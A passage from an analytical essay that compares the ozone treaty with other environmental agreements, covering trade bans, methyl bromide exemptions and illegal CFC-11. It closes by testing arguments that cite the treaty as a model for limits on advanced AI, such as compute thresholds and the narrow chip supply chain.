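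The evidence from Minamata is weaker, because the treaty has been in force only since 2017. Even so, scientific agreement, American support, payments and substitutes for most products have not together been enough to end the largest use of mercury. Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*. They credit the trade restrictions with reducing demand for mercury and its production, and with bringing about new mercury-free technologies. Some of this would have happened anyway, since the European Union and the United States had restricted mercury exports before the treaty existed.

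### How a trade threat can work without anyone using it

Economists have a more precise argument for trade measures. Barrett's 1999 article *International Cooperation and the International Commons* starts from the fact that no authority can force a country to join a treaty or stay in it. A treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that its members want to stay in it and to carry out any punishment it provides for.

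Trade restrictions on non-members can make joining a treaty worthwhile once enough other countries have joined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country saves 4 units by staying outside a treaty but loses 0.1 units of trade for every country inside. It stays out if the treaty has 20 members, because it loses only 2 units of trade, but joins if there are 60, because it would lose 6. The tipping point is 40 members, above which every such country wants to join. This may be why it mattered that the Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

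A threat to restrict trade works only if members would carry it out, and restricting trade hurts them too. Barrett thinks the ozone threat was credible because of leakage. If CFC production moved to countries outside the treaty, members would pay for cuts that achieved little, so they had their own reasons to restrict trade. When Russia said in the 1990s that it could not comply on time, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, which Barrett says worked.

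Barrett also argues that payments alone hardly increase the cooperation a treaty can sustain. In the ozone treaty, they made joining attractive to poorer countries and made it fair to threaten those that did not join. They also created a second cooperation problem, getting the rich countries to pay. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether the threats or the payments did more, because each depended on the other.

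Barrett's argument is hard to test on the ozone treaty because a trade threat that works perfectly is never carried out. The absence of sanctions is equally consistent with a threat that persuaded everyone and one that nobody needed. Other treaties help test the argument. The fur seal treaty combined a trade ban with payments and worked, while the Basel Convention had a trade ban without large payments and changed little.

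Barrett did not expect the ozone measures to suit climate change, because making any product releases some greenhouse gas and he thought it virtually impossible to calculate how much for each traded good. Since January 2026, the European Union has partly avoided this problem by applying a carbon charge to imports of a few materials, including steel, cement and aluminium, for which the calculation is manageable.

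### Putting the treaties into a truth table

Ragin's qualitative comparative analysis is a systematic way to make comparisons like these. It uses a truth table in which each row lists one combination of factors, coded as present (1) or absent (0), and the outcome of any cases with that combination. Three factors give eight rows. Here success means that the main harmful activity fell sharply, and the ozone treaty is coded as it stood after 1990.

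| Trade ban | Payments | Substitutes for the main use | Case | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Montreal | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Fur seals | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Basel | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Minamata | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Kyoto | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None | Unknown |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None | Unknown |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | None | Unknown |

The Montreal and fur seal treaties both succeeded, and in the table they differ only in whether substitutes were available. A trade ban combined with payments is therefore sufficient, with or without substitutes. Basel shows that a trade ban alone is not sufficient, and Minamata shows that payments alone are not. These results match the prediction from Barrett's argument.

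However, this result depends on how researchers code one treaty. If they code Minamata as a success (1 instead of 0) because countries are phasing out mercury in products, payments alone become sufficient and the trade ban becomes unnecessary, provided that the untested combination of payments and substitutes would also have succeeded.

A sixth case is the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships. In 1978 governments strengthened it by requiring large new oil tankers to have separate ballast tanks, so that crews would no longer wash oil into the sea. Ports could detain ships without the right equipment, which worked much like a trade ban. There were no payments, and the technology existed. Ronald Mitchell, a political scientist who studied the rules in the 1990s, found that almost all tankers complied. MARPOL therefore belongs in the same row as Basel but had the opposite outcome.

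Researchers deal with a contradictory row in one of two ways. They can calculate its consistency, the share of cases in the row that succeeded, and treat the combination as sufficient only if the share is high, often at least 0.8. Here it is 0.5, so the combination does not count as sufficient. They can also look for a missing factor. One plausible factor is whether violations are easy to see, since inspectors can see whether a tanker has separate tanks, but a container of waste is easy to mislabel. However, a fourth factor would double the table to sixteen rows, with only six cases to fill them. Whichever way researchers treat the row, MARPOL succeeded without payments, so payments are not necessary for success across treaties.

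### Lieberson's objections to small comparisons

In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson criticized this kind of reasoning from a few cases, using car accidents as an example. If two drivers are both drunk and only one crashes, the method of difference rules out drink as the cause, because it was present both times. The method gives the right answer only if causes always produce their effects, every case is coded correctly, and no causes interact.

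The objection about chance is serious for treaties. Suppose that 70% of treaties with a trade ban succeed and 30% of those without one do. If a researcher picks one of each at random, the treaty with the ban succeeds and the other fails in only 49% of pairs. In 42% both have the same result, and in 9% the ban appears to do harm. Even if bans made no difference and half of all treaties succeeded, the treaty with the ban would still be the only one to succeed in a quarter of pairs.

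Errors also add up quickly. The Montreal and Kyoto table has 18 entries. If each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 15%.

Jukka Savolainen defended Mill's methods in a 1994 reply, arguing that Lieberson had judged them by standards that do not fit their purpose. A stronger, more limited defence is that one well-documented success without substitutes refutes the claim that substitutes are necessary, even if chance contributed to the success. The claim might survive if the case was misclassified. Someone might argue, for example, that killing seals on land was itself a substitute for killing them at sea.

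Lieberson's objection about interaction applies to Mill's methods more than to Ragin's, which are designed to find combinations of conditions. Other defenders, including Mahoney, reply that good small studies combine the table with process tracing, which can show that a factor in the table played no part in the outcome. That reply is convincing for cases as well documented as ozone, but much less so when someone adds five treaties to a table after reading a page about each.

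### Studies of many treaties

Political scientists have also compared larger sets of cases. In *Polar Politics* (1993), Oran Young and Gail Osherenko led teams that tested the same hypotheses about power, interests and knowledge on five Arctic problems. Countries had reached agreements on fur seals, the Svalbard islands, polar bears and ozone, but not on the air pollution known as Arctic haze. The teams found no single explanation that covered every case. Agreement did not require a dominant country, but individual leaders played an important part in the successes. With four successes and one failure, the study is better suited to testing claims about necessary conditions than claims about sufficient ones.

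*Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), by Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues, divides 14 international regimes, including ozone, into 37 cases by phase and component. They scored how politically difficult each problem was, how well people understood it, and how much capacity the regime had to solve it, including its rules and leadership. Many regimes improved matters, even on difficult problems. Regimes did worst where interests conflicted and the problem was poorly understood. This supports the view that treaties are more likely to succeed on easy problems, but it also shows that they can succeed on hard ones.

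Helmut Breitmeier, Young and Michael Zürn took a larger sample in *Analyzing International Environmental Regimes* (2006). They divided 23 regimes into 172 smaller units and asked experts on each to code them. In 2011 Breitmeier, Underdal and Young compared the two projects. Both found that regimes make a difference, and both connected success with the distribution of power, the strength of governments pushing for action, decision rules, the depth of the rules and knowledge of the problem. They also concluded that such factors work in combination. The 172 units provide less new evidence than 172 separate regimes would, because the parts of one regime share members, history and often an expert coder.

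Newer work counts what treaties contain instead of using expert scores. Morin and colleagues analysed 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. They looked for 48 kinds of trade provision, 28 that restrict trade and 20 that encourage it, and counted how often countries later amended each treaty and how many countries joined after it entered into force.

| Feature | Later amendments | Later members |
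|---|---|---|
| Each extra kind of trade restriction | About 23% more | About 15% more |
| Provisions that encourage trade | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| A funding mechanism | About half as many, on weak evidence | More |
| An enforcement mechanism | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| The United States among the first signatories | More | More |

The percentages come from their basic model, which adjusts for a treaty's length and age. Trade restrictions are associated with more amendments only in treaties that have a formal amendment procedure, so this result also depends on a combination of factors. According to Morin and colleagues, the pattern arises because restrictions help companies that sell alternatives, which then lobby for stricter rules, while companies in countries outside the treaty lose markets and press their governments to join.

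The results for membership are weaker than the table suggests. When Morin and colleagues control for the combined economic size or population of the original members, the estimated effect of trade restrictions falls by a third to a half and is only marginally significant. Access to a large market may therefore explain much of what attracts countries to treaties with trade restrictions. Negotiators may also put trade restrictions into treaties on problems they already expect to take seriously, and that seriousness would lead to later amendments.

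A treaty can also gain amendments and members, as Basel has, without reducing pollution. In a 2022 review of 224 studies of treaties in many fields, Steven Hoffman and colleagues examined the effects themselves and concluded that most treaties outside trade and finance had failed to produce their intended effects. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve the results. This need not contradict the enforcement row above, because Morin and colleagues counted later amendments and members rather than measuring what treaties achieved. Strong penalties could make a treaty effective for the same reason that they make some countries reluctant to join it.

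## Comparing chemicals controlled by the same treaty

Comparing chemicals controlled by the ozone treaty avoids much of the difficulty of comparing different treaties. For each group of chemicals, the treaty has the same secretariat, almost the same members, and the same kinds of trade rule, expert panel and fund. The chemicals differ, as do their manufacturers, users and available substitutes.

Epidemiologists make a similar comparison between siblings. If one sister smoked and the other did not, their parents' income cannot explain why only one has lung disease. Likewise, a trade rule that covered both CFCs and HCFCs cannot by itself explain why industrial countries had nine years to stop making CFCs and 28 to stop making HCFCs.

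| Chemicals | First limit agreed | Deadline for industrial countries | Years between | What users could switch to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halons | 1987 | 1994 | 7 | Existing stocks and less waste |
| CFCs | 1987 | 1996 | 9 | HCFCs, HFCs, water-based cleaning |
| Methyl bromide | 1992 | 2005 | 13 | Other fumigants and farming methods, though growers disputed this |
| HCFCs | 1992 | 2020 | 28 | Mainly HFCs |
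| HFCs | 2016 | 2036, for an 85% cut | 20 | Newer synthetic gases, ammonia, propane, carbon dioxide |

The conditions differ somewhat among the five groups of chemicals. All 198 parties accept the limits on CFCs, but 22 had not ratified the Kigali Amendment on HFCs by mid-November 2026, and the ban on trading HFCs with non-parties starts only in 2033. Still, these groups have far more in common than the Montreal and Kyoto protocols do.

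### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi. Farmers inject it into soil before planting, and shippers fumigate grain, timber and other cargo with it. The United States used about 25,000 tonnes in 1991, almost 40% of the world total, and half of the US total was used on tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. In *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, the sociologist Brian Gareau (2010) uses the chemical to argue that the treaty worked for CFCs because the largest producers stood to gain.

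At first the United States wanted the strictest limits on methyl bromide. Its Clean Air Act required it to end production of any chemical this harmful to ozone, so in 1992 American negotiators asked industrial countries to stop producing it by 2000. France and Israel, where large producers were based, opposed any restriction, and governments agreed only to freeze production from 1995. The treaty's experts later calculated that eliminating methyl bromide by 2001 would cut the cumulative excess chlorine in the atmosphere by 13%, more than any other remaining measure.

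In 1997 governments agreed that developed countries would cut methyl bromide by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001 and 70% in 2003, and phase it out in 2005. Developing countries had until 2015. The United States had planned to phase it out in 2001 but moved its deadline to 2005.

At the 1997 meeting, the parties also decided who could keep using methyl bromide after the deadline, and the rule was looser than the one for CFCs. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use of CFCs qualified as "essential" only if it was "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society". Asthma inhalers qualified, and Russia's last exemption for them was for 2014. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use of methyl bromide could qualify as "critical" if going without it would cause "a significant market disruption". Both rules also required that no feasible alternative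 exist. But the government applying for a critical use judged the market disruption itself, and the parties asked their expert panel to review only the other conditions.

Thirteen industrial countries had asked for exemptions by March 2004, and the United States asked for the most, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The exemptions came to 16,050 tonnes for 2005, when use was supposed to end. For 2006 they came to 13,014 tonnes, according to UN News' *Parties to UN-backed treaty further reduce use of ozone-destroying pesticide* (2005). The American share for 2005 was about 9,400 tonnes, or 37% of the 1991 level. That was more than all American users had consumed in 2003, according to the campaign group PAN North America's *U.S. Muscles Montreal Protocol on MB Limits* (2004). The list of American uses in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* includes strawberries, tomatoes,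 peppers, melons, orchards, turf and 0.9 tonnes for smokehouse ham. Strawberry and tomato fields account for just over half of the allowance, though Gareau describes it as being for those two crops.

Methyl bromide exemptions fell faster elsewhere than in the United States, which held more than 90% of the total by 2009. The treaty's methyl bromide committee had reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of uses, and in 2003 that they were viable for strawberries and tomatoes. American officials responded with studies from particular sites in the United States. When other governments resisted the American request in November 2003, an American delegate warned that refusal could "shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported such treaties. Gareau reads this as a threat to withdraw, though the delegate's words were vaguer.

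Economists disagreed about the cost of ending methyl bromide use partly because they were measuring different things. One group found that ending it was efficient for society as a whole. Another, with funding from the California Strawberry Commission, found that some American growers would lose sales to foreign competitors. Both findings could be right. The CFC rule gave little weight to losses like the growers', while the methyl bromide rule made them grounds for an exemption.

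The phase-out of methyl bromide was delayed but did not collapse. American exemptions had fallen to a little over 5,000 tonnes by 2007, about a fifth of 1991 use. But parties were still granting exemptions for 2015 and 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/6*, and governments were still applying for them in 2024, according to the *Evaluation of Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide Submitted in 2024* (2024) by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. Methyl bromide therefore counts as a failure if the outcome is "production ended by the deadline" and as a partial success if it is "production fell by most of its original level".

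### Few producers, and what they wanted

In the 1990s, Great Lakes Chemical and Albemarle in the United States and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel made about 75% of the world's methyl bromide. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had about a quarter of the CFC market, so no three CFC producers together could have had much more than 75%. By this measure, the methyl bromide industry was at least as concentrated as the CFC industry, yet its phase-out took longer and governments allowed far more exceptions. Having few producers is therefore not sufficient for an on-time phase-out, even with the treaty's trade rules and expert panels.

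Concentration may even have helped the opponents. According to the campaign group CorpWatch's *Methyl Bromide Working Group*, the three companies and a fumigation firm ran a joint lobby that disputed the science, denied that alternatives existed and built alliances with growers.

A supporter of the concentration argument could reply that having few producers helps when the largest of them would gain from a limit. This claim, which combines concentration with the producers' interests, is easier to defend and close to Gareau's own explanation. CFC producers expected to sell the substitutes, but the methyl bromide producers on the expert committee had no plans to sell any.

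Halons are a problem for Gareau's explanation. The treaty's halon committee at first recommended cutting production by only 60%, because the substitutes were imperfect. Production in industrial countries nevertheless ended before that of CFCs, and before chemical alternatives were fully on the market. Users had been releasing most of their halon when there was no fire, so they could manage for years on existing stocks if they stopped wasting it. The fastest phase-out in the table therefore depended on users being able to do without new production at little cost, rather than on producers having a profitable replacement ready. American strawberry growers said they could not do without new production at little cost.

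### HCFCs and HFCs

HCFCs destroy 2 to 10% as much ozone as CFCs, and Gareau reports that they earned their producers up to ten times as much as CFCs did. Companies that had invested in HCFCs wanted time to sell them. In 1990 governments set only a non-binding goal of ending HCFC production by 2040. In 1992 they moved the date up to 2030. In 2007 they moved it up to 2020 for industrial countries, apart from small amounts for servicing old equipment. By 2007 the same producers were selling HFCs. Developing countries froze HCFCs in 2013, made their first cut of 10% in 2015 and must finish phasing them out by 2030.

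The slow schedule has worked so far. Rooper (2024), in *An International Climate Success Story*, reports that HCFC levels in the atmosphere have started to fall and are down about 0.75%. Rooper calls this the first recorded decrease in any man-made greenhouse gas, but CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and their levels began falling much earlier.

HFCs allow a test of a different factor, American leadership, which varied while the treaty stayed the same. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026) describes how the United States fell behind. Congress passed a law to reduce HFCs in 2020 and the Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022, but Congress has since stopped American contributions to the Multilateral Fund, which historically made up a quarter of the fund's income. In April 2026, the article predicted that the Environmental Protection Agency would delay parts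 of the 2020 law by up to a decade.

The European Union reduced its HFCs by more than 40% between 2015 and 2023, and Canada's were 25% below its baseline by 2022. More than 26,000 European supermarkets had stopped using HFCs by 2020, compared with 600 in the United States. American leadership was therefore not necessary for these early cuts. The treaty may not have been necessary for them either, since the European Union began limiting HFCs before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment.

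In 2010 Gareau predicted that without scientific certainty and a clear economic gain for the United States, future phase-outs would be "unlikely at the worst, sluggish at best". The European cuts count against a strong reading of that prediction. But the American chemical and cooling industries have supported the HFC limits, partly because they sell the replacements and fear losing foreign markets, which fits his account of CFCs well.

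### CFC-11 after the phase-out

Universal membership and regular reporting do not guarantee compliance. Parties send the secretariat annual figures on what they produce, import and export. In 2013 the head of the Ozone Secretariat told governments that all 183 parties that had reported so far were in full compliance, but someone had already started making CFC-11 again.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half since 2012. Scientists expected some emissions because old foams still leak the gas, but those leaks should decrease as the stock shrinks. The measurements implied that world emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. That increase is less than 2% of the world's combined production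 of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1974, but it was a clear breach of a complete ban. The difference in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres pointed to a source in the north, and other pollutants in the same air samples pointed to eastern Asia.

In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced part of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and models of how wind carries gases. They found that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. They could not tell where the rest came from because few stations elsewhere were close enough to possible sources. The Environmental Investigation Agency had also found Chinese companies using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because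 it was cheaper than the legal chemicals.

Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. China had inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and the publicity had embarrassed the government. Nobody imposed trade penalties, so imposing them was not necessary to stop the breach, though the threat of them may still have mattered.

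The episode refutes the claim that universal membership and reporting are sufficient for compliance. A factory that hides its production from its own government will not appear in that government's report. Scientists instead detected the cheating by measuring the air. Parties have been slow to respond. At their November 2026 meeting, they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few, or on stronger measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The unexplained emissions of HFC-23 may be harder to trace as a result.

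### Sabel and Victor's explanation

In *Fixing the Climate* (2022), Charles Sabel, a legal scholar at Columbia University, and David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argue that the treaty succeeded because it organised problem-solving sector by sector, and that most people credit the wrong features. According to the International Science Council's summary of the book, governments began with only a "thin" agreement about the danger and wrote few details into the rules. Companies and local regulators then had to find out what worked in each sector, such as refrigerators or circuit boards. Expert committees compared the results, and regular reviews tightened the rules as solutions appeared. Sabel and Victor call this experimentalist governance and recommend it for climate change.

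The halon phase-out fits their account well. The committee started out doubtful but then learned how much halon users were wasting, and within a few years the target moved from a partial cut to a complete phase-out.

Methyl bromide also had a committee, with 65 members at first, but its phase-out was slow, so expert committees are not enough. Sabel and Victor could answer that this committee worked differently because it included producers with nothing to gain from a solution. Its co-chair, Jonathan Banks, said that the industry "has no business interest in alternatives". A government could also get around the committee by declaring a market disruption. This answer is reasonable, but it changes the claim, because problem-solving now also needs participants who want the problem solved and a deadline that is hard to escape. It becomes one part of a combination.

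Comparing two uses of methyl bromide separates the effect of a deadline from that of expert study. The treaty exempts fumigation for quarantine and before shipment, which importing countries often require to keep out pests. The same committee studies both this use and soil fumigation, and the same companies supply both. Soil fumigation had a deadline and shrank to almost nothing. Quarantine use had none and has stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for about two decades, although TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) covers alternatives ranging from phosphine to heat and irradiation. Expert study without a deadline evidently did little to reduce quarantine use.

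That comparison has a weakness, because an exporter cannot switch to another treatment until the importing country accepts it. Even so, it is better evidence than the steady fall in critical-use exemptions, which fits Sabel and Victor's account of yearly review but would also have happened if growers had adopted new fumigants at their own pace. Overall, the variation between chemicals supports the view that problem-solving helped the treaty succeed, but gives little support to the view that it was the main cause.

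### Related chemicals, and factors they share

The five groups of chemicals influenced one another, so they are not independent cases. Companies developed HCFCs and HFCs because the treaty limited CFCs, and negotiators in 1992 and 2016 knew how the earlier phase-outs had gone. Later phase-outs also affected earlier ones. Limits on HCFC-141b, a chemical used to make foam, reduced its supply in China and made illegal CFC-11 more attractive, so the success of the HCFC phase-out contributed to a breach of the CFC phase-out.

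Statisticians have a formula for how much this kind of dependence matters. If the outcomes of *n* cases all have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry about as much information about the average outcome as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent cases. With five groups of chemicals and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 5 / 3, or about 1.7 cases. The formula does not apply to a claim of sufficiency, because a single clear counterexample can refute such a claim. The methyl bromide and CFC-11 results are therefore the firmest in the comparison.

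The chemicals are also a selected group, because they are the ones governments agreed to control. Nitrous oxide, which comes mostly from farm soils and fertiliser, is now the most important ozone-depleting gas that people emit, and the treaty does not limit it. In July 2026 Lesotho withdrew a proposal merely to ask the treaty's experts for a further assessment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). Like the forest problem, nitrous oxide involves millions of users and no single industry. Leaving it out of the comparison makes the treaty's methods seem to suit any ozone-depleting gas.

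Finally, the comparison cannot test the effect of a factor that all the chemicals share. The same treaty covered them all, with its trade rules, fund, expert panels and procedure for tightening limits, and each chemical had fairly few producers when governments first limited it. Any of these factors could have been necessary for every phase-out, or for none, and the differences between the chemicals would look the same.

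## Testing arguments that use the ozone treaty as a model for AI

Since about 2023, researchers and campaigners have been calling for a treaty to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them worry that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, could escape human control and kill everyone. Several cite the ozone treaty, but for different purposes. Some use it as an existence proof that governments have done something similar before, which requires only one success. Others treat it as a recipe and want to copy the feature they think made it work, which requires that feature to be close to a sufficient condition. Others use it to list prerequisites that a problem must meet before a treaty can succeed, which requires those prerequisites to be necessary conditions.

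### Existence proofs

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence. In his August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, he cites the Montreal Protocol alongside arms control treaties to answer people who think it absurd to regulate AI development at all. He claims only that the measures in his draft treaty "have been done before to some extent", and he warns that this doesn't make them easy.

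The ozone treaty is enough on its own to refute the idea that governments never give up a profitable product, whatever the reasons for its success. Choosing the case because it succeeded does not weaken this argument, since only a success could refute that idea.

Few opponents of an AI treaty go that far. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) makes the narrower argument that no major power will agree to hold back its AI while its adversaries try to advance theirs. The ozone treaty doesn't answer this objection, because countries competed over CFCs for sales, not military advantage. Arms control treaties are better counterexamples, and Thierer accepts that treaties have helped with some threats from nuclear and chemical weapons.

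Scher lists several differences between AI and his precedents, including that AI becomes more useful as it becomes more dangerous and that people don't yet fear it as they fear chemical weapons. He also compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with the $4 trillion stock market value of Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips. The first figure measures yearly sales, but the second reflects the profits that investors expect over many years. Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025 were about $130 billion, which is 13 times Scher's figure for CFCs, while its stock market value is 400 times that figure. Even a correct ratio would show only that limits on AI could cost more. Sunstein's argument about ozone depends on costs relative to benefits, and if Scher is right about the danger, the benefits of an AI treaty would be larger too.

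The description of *The Crisis That United Humanity*, an episode of the podcast Your Undivided Attention that looks for lessons for AI, overstates the precedent. It says that all 198 members of the United Nations signed in Montreal two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. The UN has 193 members, and 24 countries and the European Economic Community backed the 1987 text. The mistake could lead people to conclude that an AI treaty has to wait for every country, when the ozone treaty started with about an eighth of its present members.

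### Recipes

Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a blog post about climate change and social media, calls a binding, enforceable agreement "the decisive ingredient" for the ozone layer. This comes close to claiming that such an agreement is sufficient, but the Basel Convention is binding and has hardly reduced the waste trade. Calling an agreement decisive also doesn't tell campaigners, who already know they lack one, how to get it.

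The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits the treaty's success to a mix of incentives and penalties, and recommends learning from it to hold states accountable for cyberattacks. But the treaty's penalties worked by withholding goods. In a June 2026 blog post about climate change, Florian Jehn argues that this was possible because the controlled chemicals were a narrow class of goods. A cyberattack needs no special goods, so a penalty would have to target something else, such as bank accounts or unrelated trade.

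Advanced AI chips are a narrow class of expensive physical goods, so governments can withhold them. A trained AI model is a file, and customs controls can't stop it at a border once someone has released or stolen it. Trade measures could therefore limit a country's ability to train new models much more effectively than its use of existing ones.

In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many people discuss AI risk, Josephine Schwab proposes copying two features of the ozone treaty. The first is measurable thresholds. Schwab writes that the treaty worked because scientists gave policymakers specific indicators to act on, and suggests legally binding tests of what AI systems can do before companies release them.

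The ozone indicators did less than this suggests. Ozone-depletion potential ranked the chemicals but did not show how much of them was safe, and governments settled on a 50% cut by bargaining. A capability threshold is supposed to mark where danger begins, which is harder than ranking chemicals. Schwab acknowledges that the speed of AI development has made such benchmarks difficult to set. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have thresholds for extra caution but no common benchmark.

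Computing power is easier to compare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes to ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and to monitor those above 10²². Like ozone-depletion potential, counting operations gives every country the same scale, but this scale is less stable. A tonne of CFC-11 does about as much damage now as it did in 1987, while better algorithms and data make a model trained with 10²⁴ operations more capable each year. An AI treaty would have to tighten its limits just to keep the danger constant, so a procedure like the ozone treaty's adjustments would matter even more.

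Schwab also proposes penalizing states that stay out of a treaty or leave it, as the ozone treaty did with its trade measures. Leaving the ozone treaty is legally simple, since a party that has been bound for four years can withdraw with a year's notice, but as an outsider it then loses trade in the controlled chemicals. Being able to leave quickly matters more for AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of about four months, because that is the fastest that anyone has built a leading data centre. With a longer period, an outsider could overtake members while they were still waiting to leave.

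### Prerequisites

Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety draw a more cautious lesson in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). They write that the ozone treaty shows how cooperation "can work when certain conditions are met", and name three. Read literally, this implies nothing about problems that lack those conditions. But readers can easily take "when" to mean "only when", which turns an encouraging remark into a claim that the conditions are necessary.

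| Condition | What existed when governments signed in 1987 | Could it have been necessary for the signing? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear scientific consensus on the risks | Agreement that growing emissions were dangerous, but not that current emissions were | Only in a weaker form |
| Identifiable alternative technologies | Candidates that were at least five years from use | Yes, if identifying them is enough |
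| Economic arrangements that address distributional concerns | Ten extra years for poorer countries, but no fund | Yes, if extra time counts |

The conditions pass only if they are worded loosely, which makes them much less informative. For example, nearly every treaty among many countries has some economic arrangement.

Whether AI meets the first condition depends on the same wording. Grey and Segerie list well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which range from below 0.01% to 99.9%. Ozone scientists in the 1980s also disagreed widely, but their models all indicated that rapid growth in emissions was dangerous. There is no comparable model for superintelligence. A strict reading would therefore rule out an AI treaty for now, but a loose one that requires only that many experts see a serious risk would not.

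Pessimists often make the reverse argument, pointing to something AI lacks. In a September 2024 thread started by Tom Dlal on the same forum, one participant called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and therefore a poor guide to AI, because the industry was concentrated and substitution was simple. If that is right, it is a good reason to reject the optimistic claim that what worked for ozone will work for AI. To show that an AI treaty is impossible, a pessimist would also have to show that no treaty can succeed without those advantages.

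A pessimist can't use the ozone treaty to establish that its advantages were necessary, because by Dion's formula a single success that had them is only weak evidence of this. It is about equally weak evidence for an optimist who wants to show that some feature is sufficient. The pessimist has a further problem with substitutes, because in 1987 finished ones did not exist for the main uses of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the fur seal treaty succeeded without any.

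According to R Street's summary of Thierer's study, AI bans and pauses are largely futile because many nations will not agree to them. But the ozone treaty did not need many nations to enter into force, as long as its members accounted for most of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The Korea Times reports that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%, so an agreement between the two could cover about 90%. This weakens the objection that many nations will not agree, but not Thierer's point about rivals, because these two governments are the main rivals.

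### From few producers to an AI treaty

One argument combines a claim about ozone with a fact about AI: "The ozone treaty worked because there were few producers. Few companies make advanced AI chips. So an AI treaty can work." Someone in Dlal's thread replied with a similar argument about AI companies, saying that AI is also a concentrated industry with only a handful of leading labs. The version about chips is stronger because making chips is harder than copying models.

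The claim that advanced chips depend on a few suppliers is well supported. In a 2026 opinion article in Mint, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, point out that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and each take 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship. ASML depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips, and Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories in the world make all the main processing parts. By comparison, the Stimson Center cites a source that counted 15 makers of ozone-depleting substances.

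The outcome is much less clear, because an AI treaty could "work" in the sense that governments sign it, that they obey it, or that it prevents a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues say that their proposal would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but that the political will does not exist. The July version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeats both statements. Having few producers could make governments more likely to obey a treaty without making them more likely to sign it.

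The argument that AI resembles CFCs because both have few producers goes wrong by treating two different mechanisms as the same. People credit the small number of CFC producers with making agreement easier, because when DuPont changed sides the others could follow. For AI, the usual claim is that a small number of factories makes it easier to count chips and catch cheats. Even perfect evidence about DuPont would do little to show that. The ozone treaty's own record on catching cheats is poor, since its reporting system missed the illegal CFC-11.

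The first premise is also too strong. The methyl bromide phase-out shows that having few producers is not sufficient, and MARPOL, which changed how thousands of ships were built, shows that treaties can succeed without this condition. At most, having few producers helped the ozone treaty succeed, or was part of a combination of conditions that was sufficient.

The chip industry is better evidence. The Berkeley professors estimate that training a model significantly beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years, which would be hard to hide. Scher notes that a single H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much electricity as a home, so a large data centre uses as much as a town. But he thinks smaller data centres would be much harder to find. His draft covers any group of chips equivalent to eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000, and he hopes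 few individuals own that many. Techniques for checking what chips are doing are at an early stage. Scher and colleagues warn that the supply chain may not stay this narrow.

A conclusion at the strength the evidence allows would be:

Few factories make advanced AI chips, so governments that agreed to limit large training runs could probably track most new chips. This would make the limit easier to enforce while the supply chain stays narrow, provided that they also find most of the chips already sold. But easier enforcement does not show that governments will agree to a limit.

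The argument no longer depends on the ozone treaty, because its support comes entirely from facts about chips. Anyone who still wants to use the treaty has to argue that having few producers would also change what the chip companies and their governments want.

### Moving a cause to a new setting

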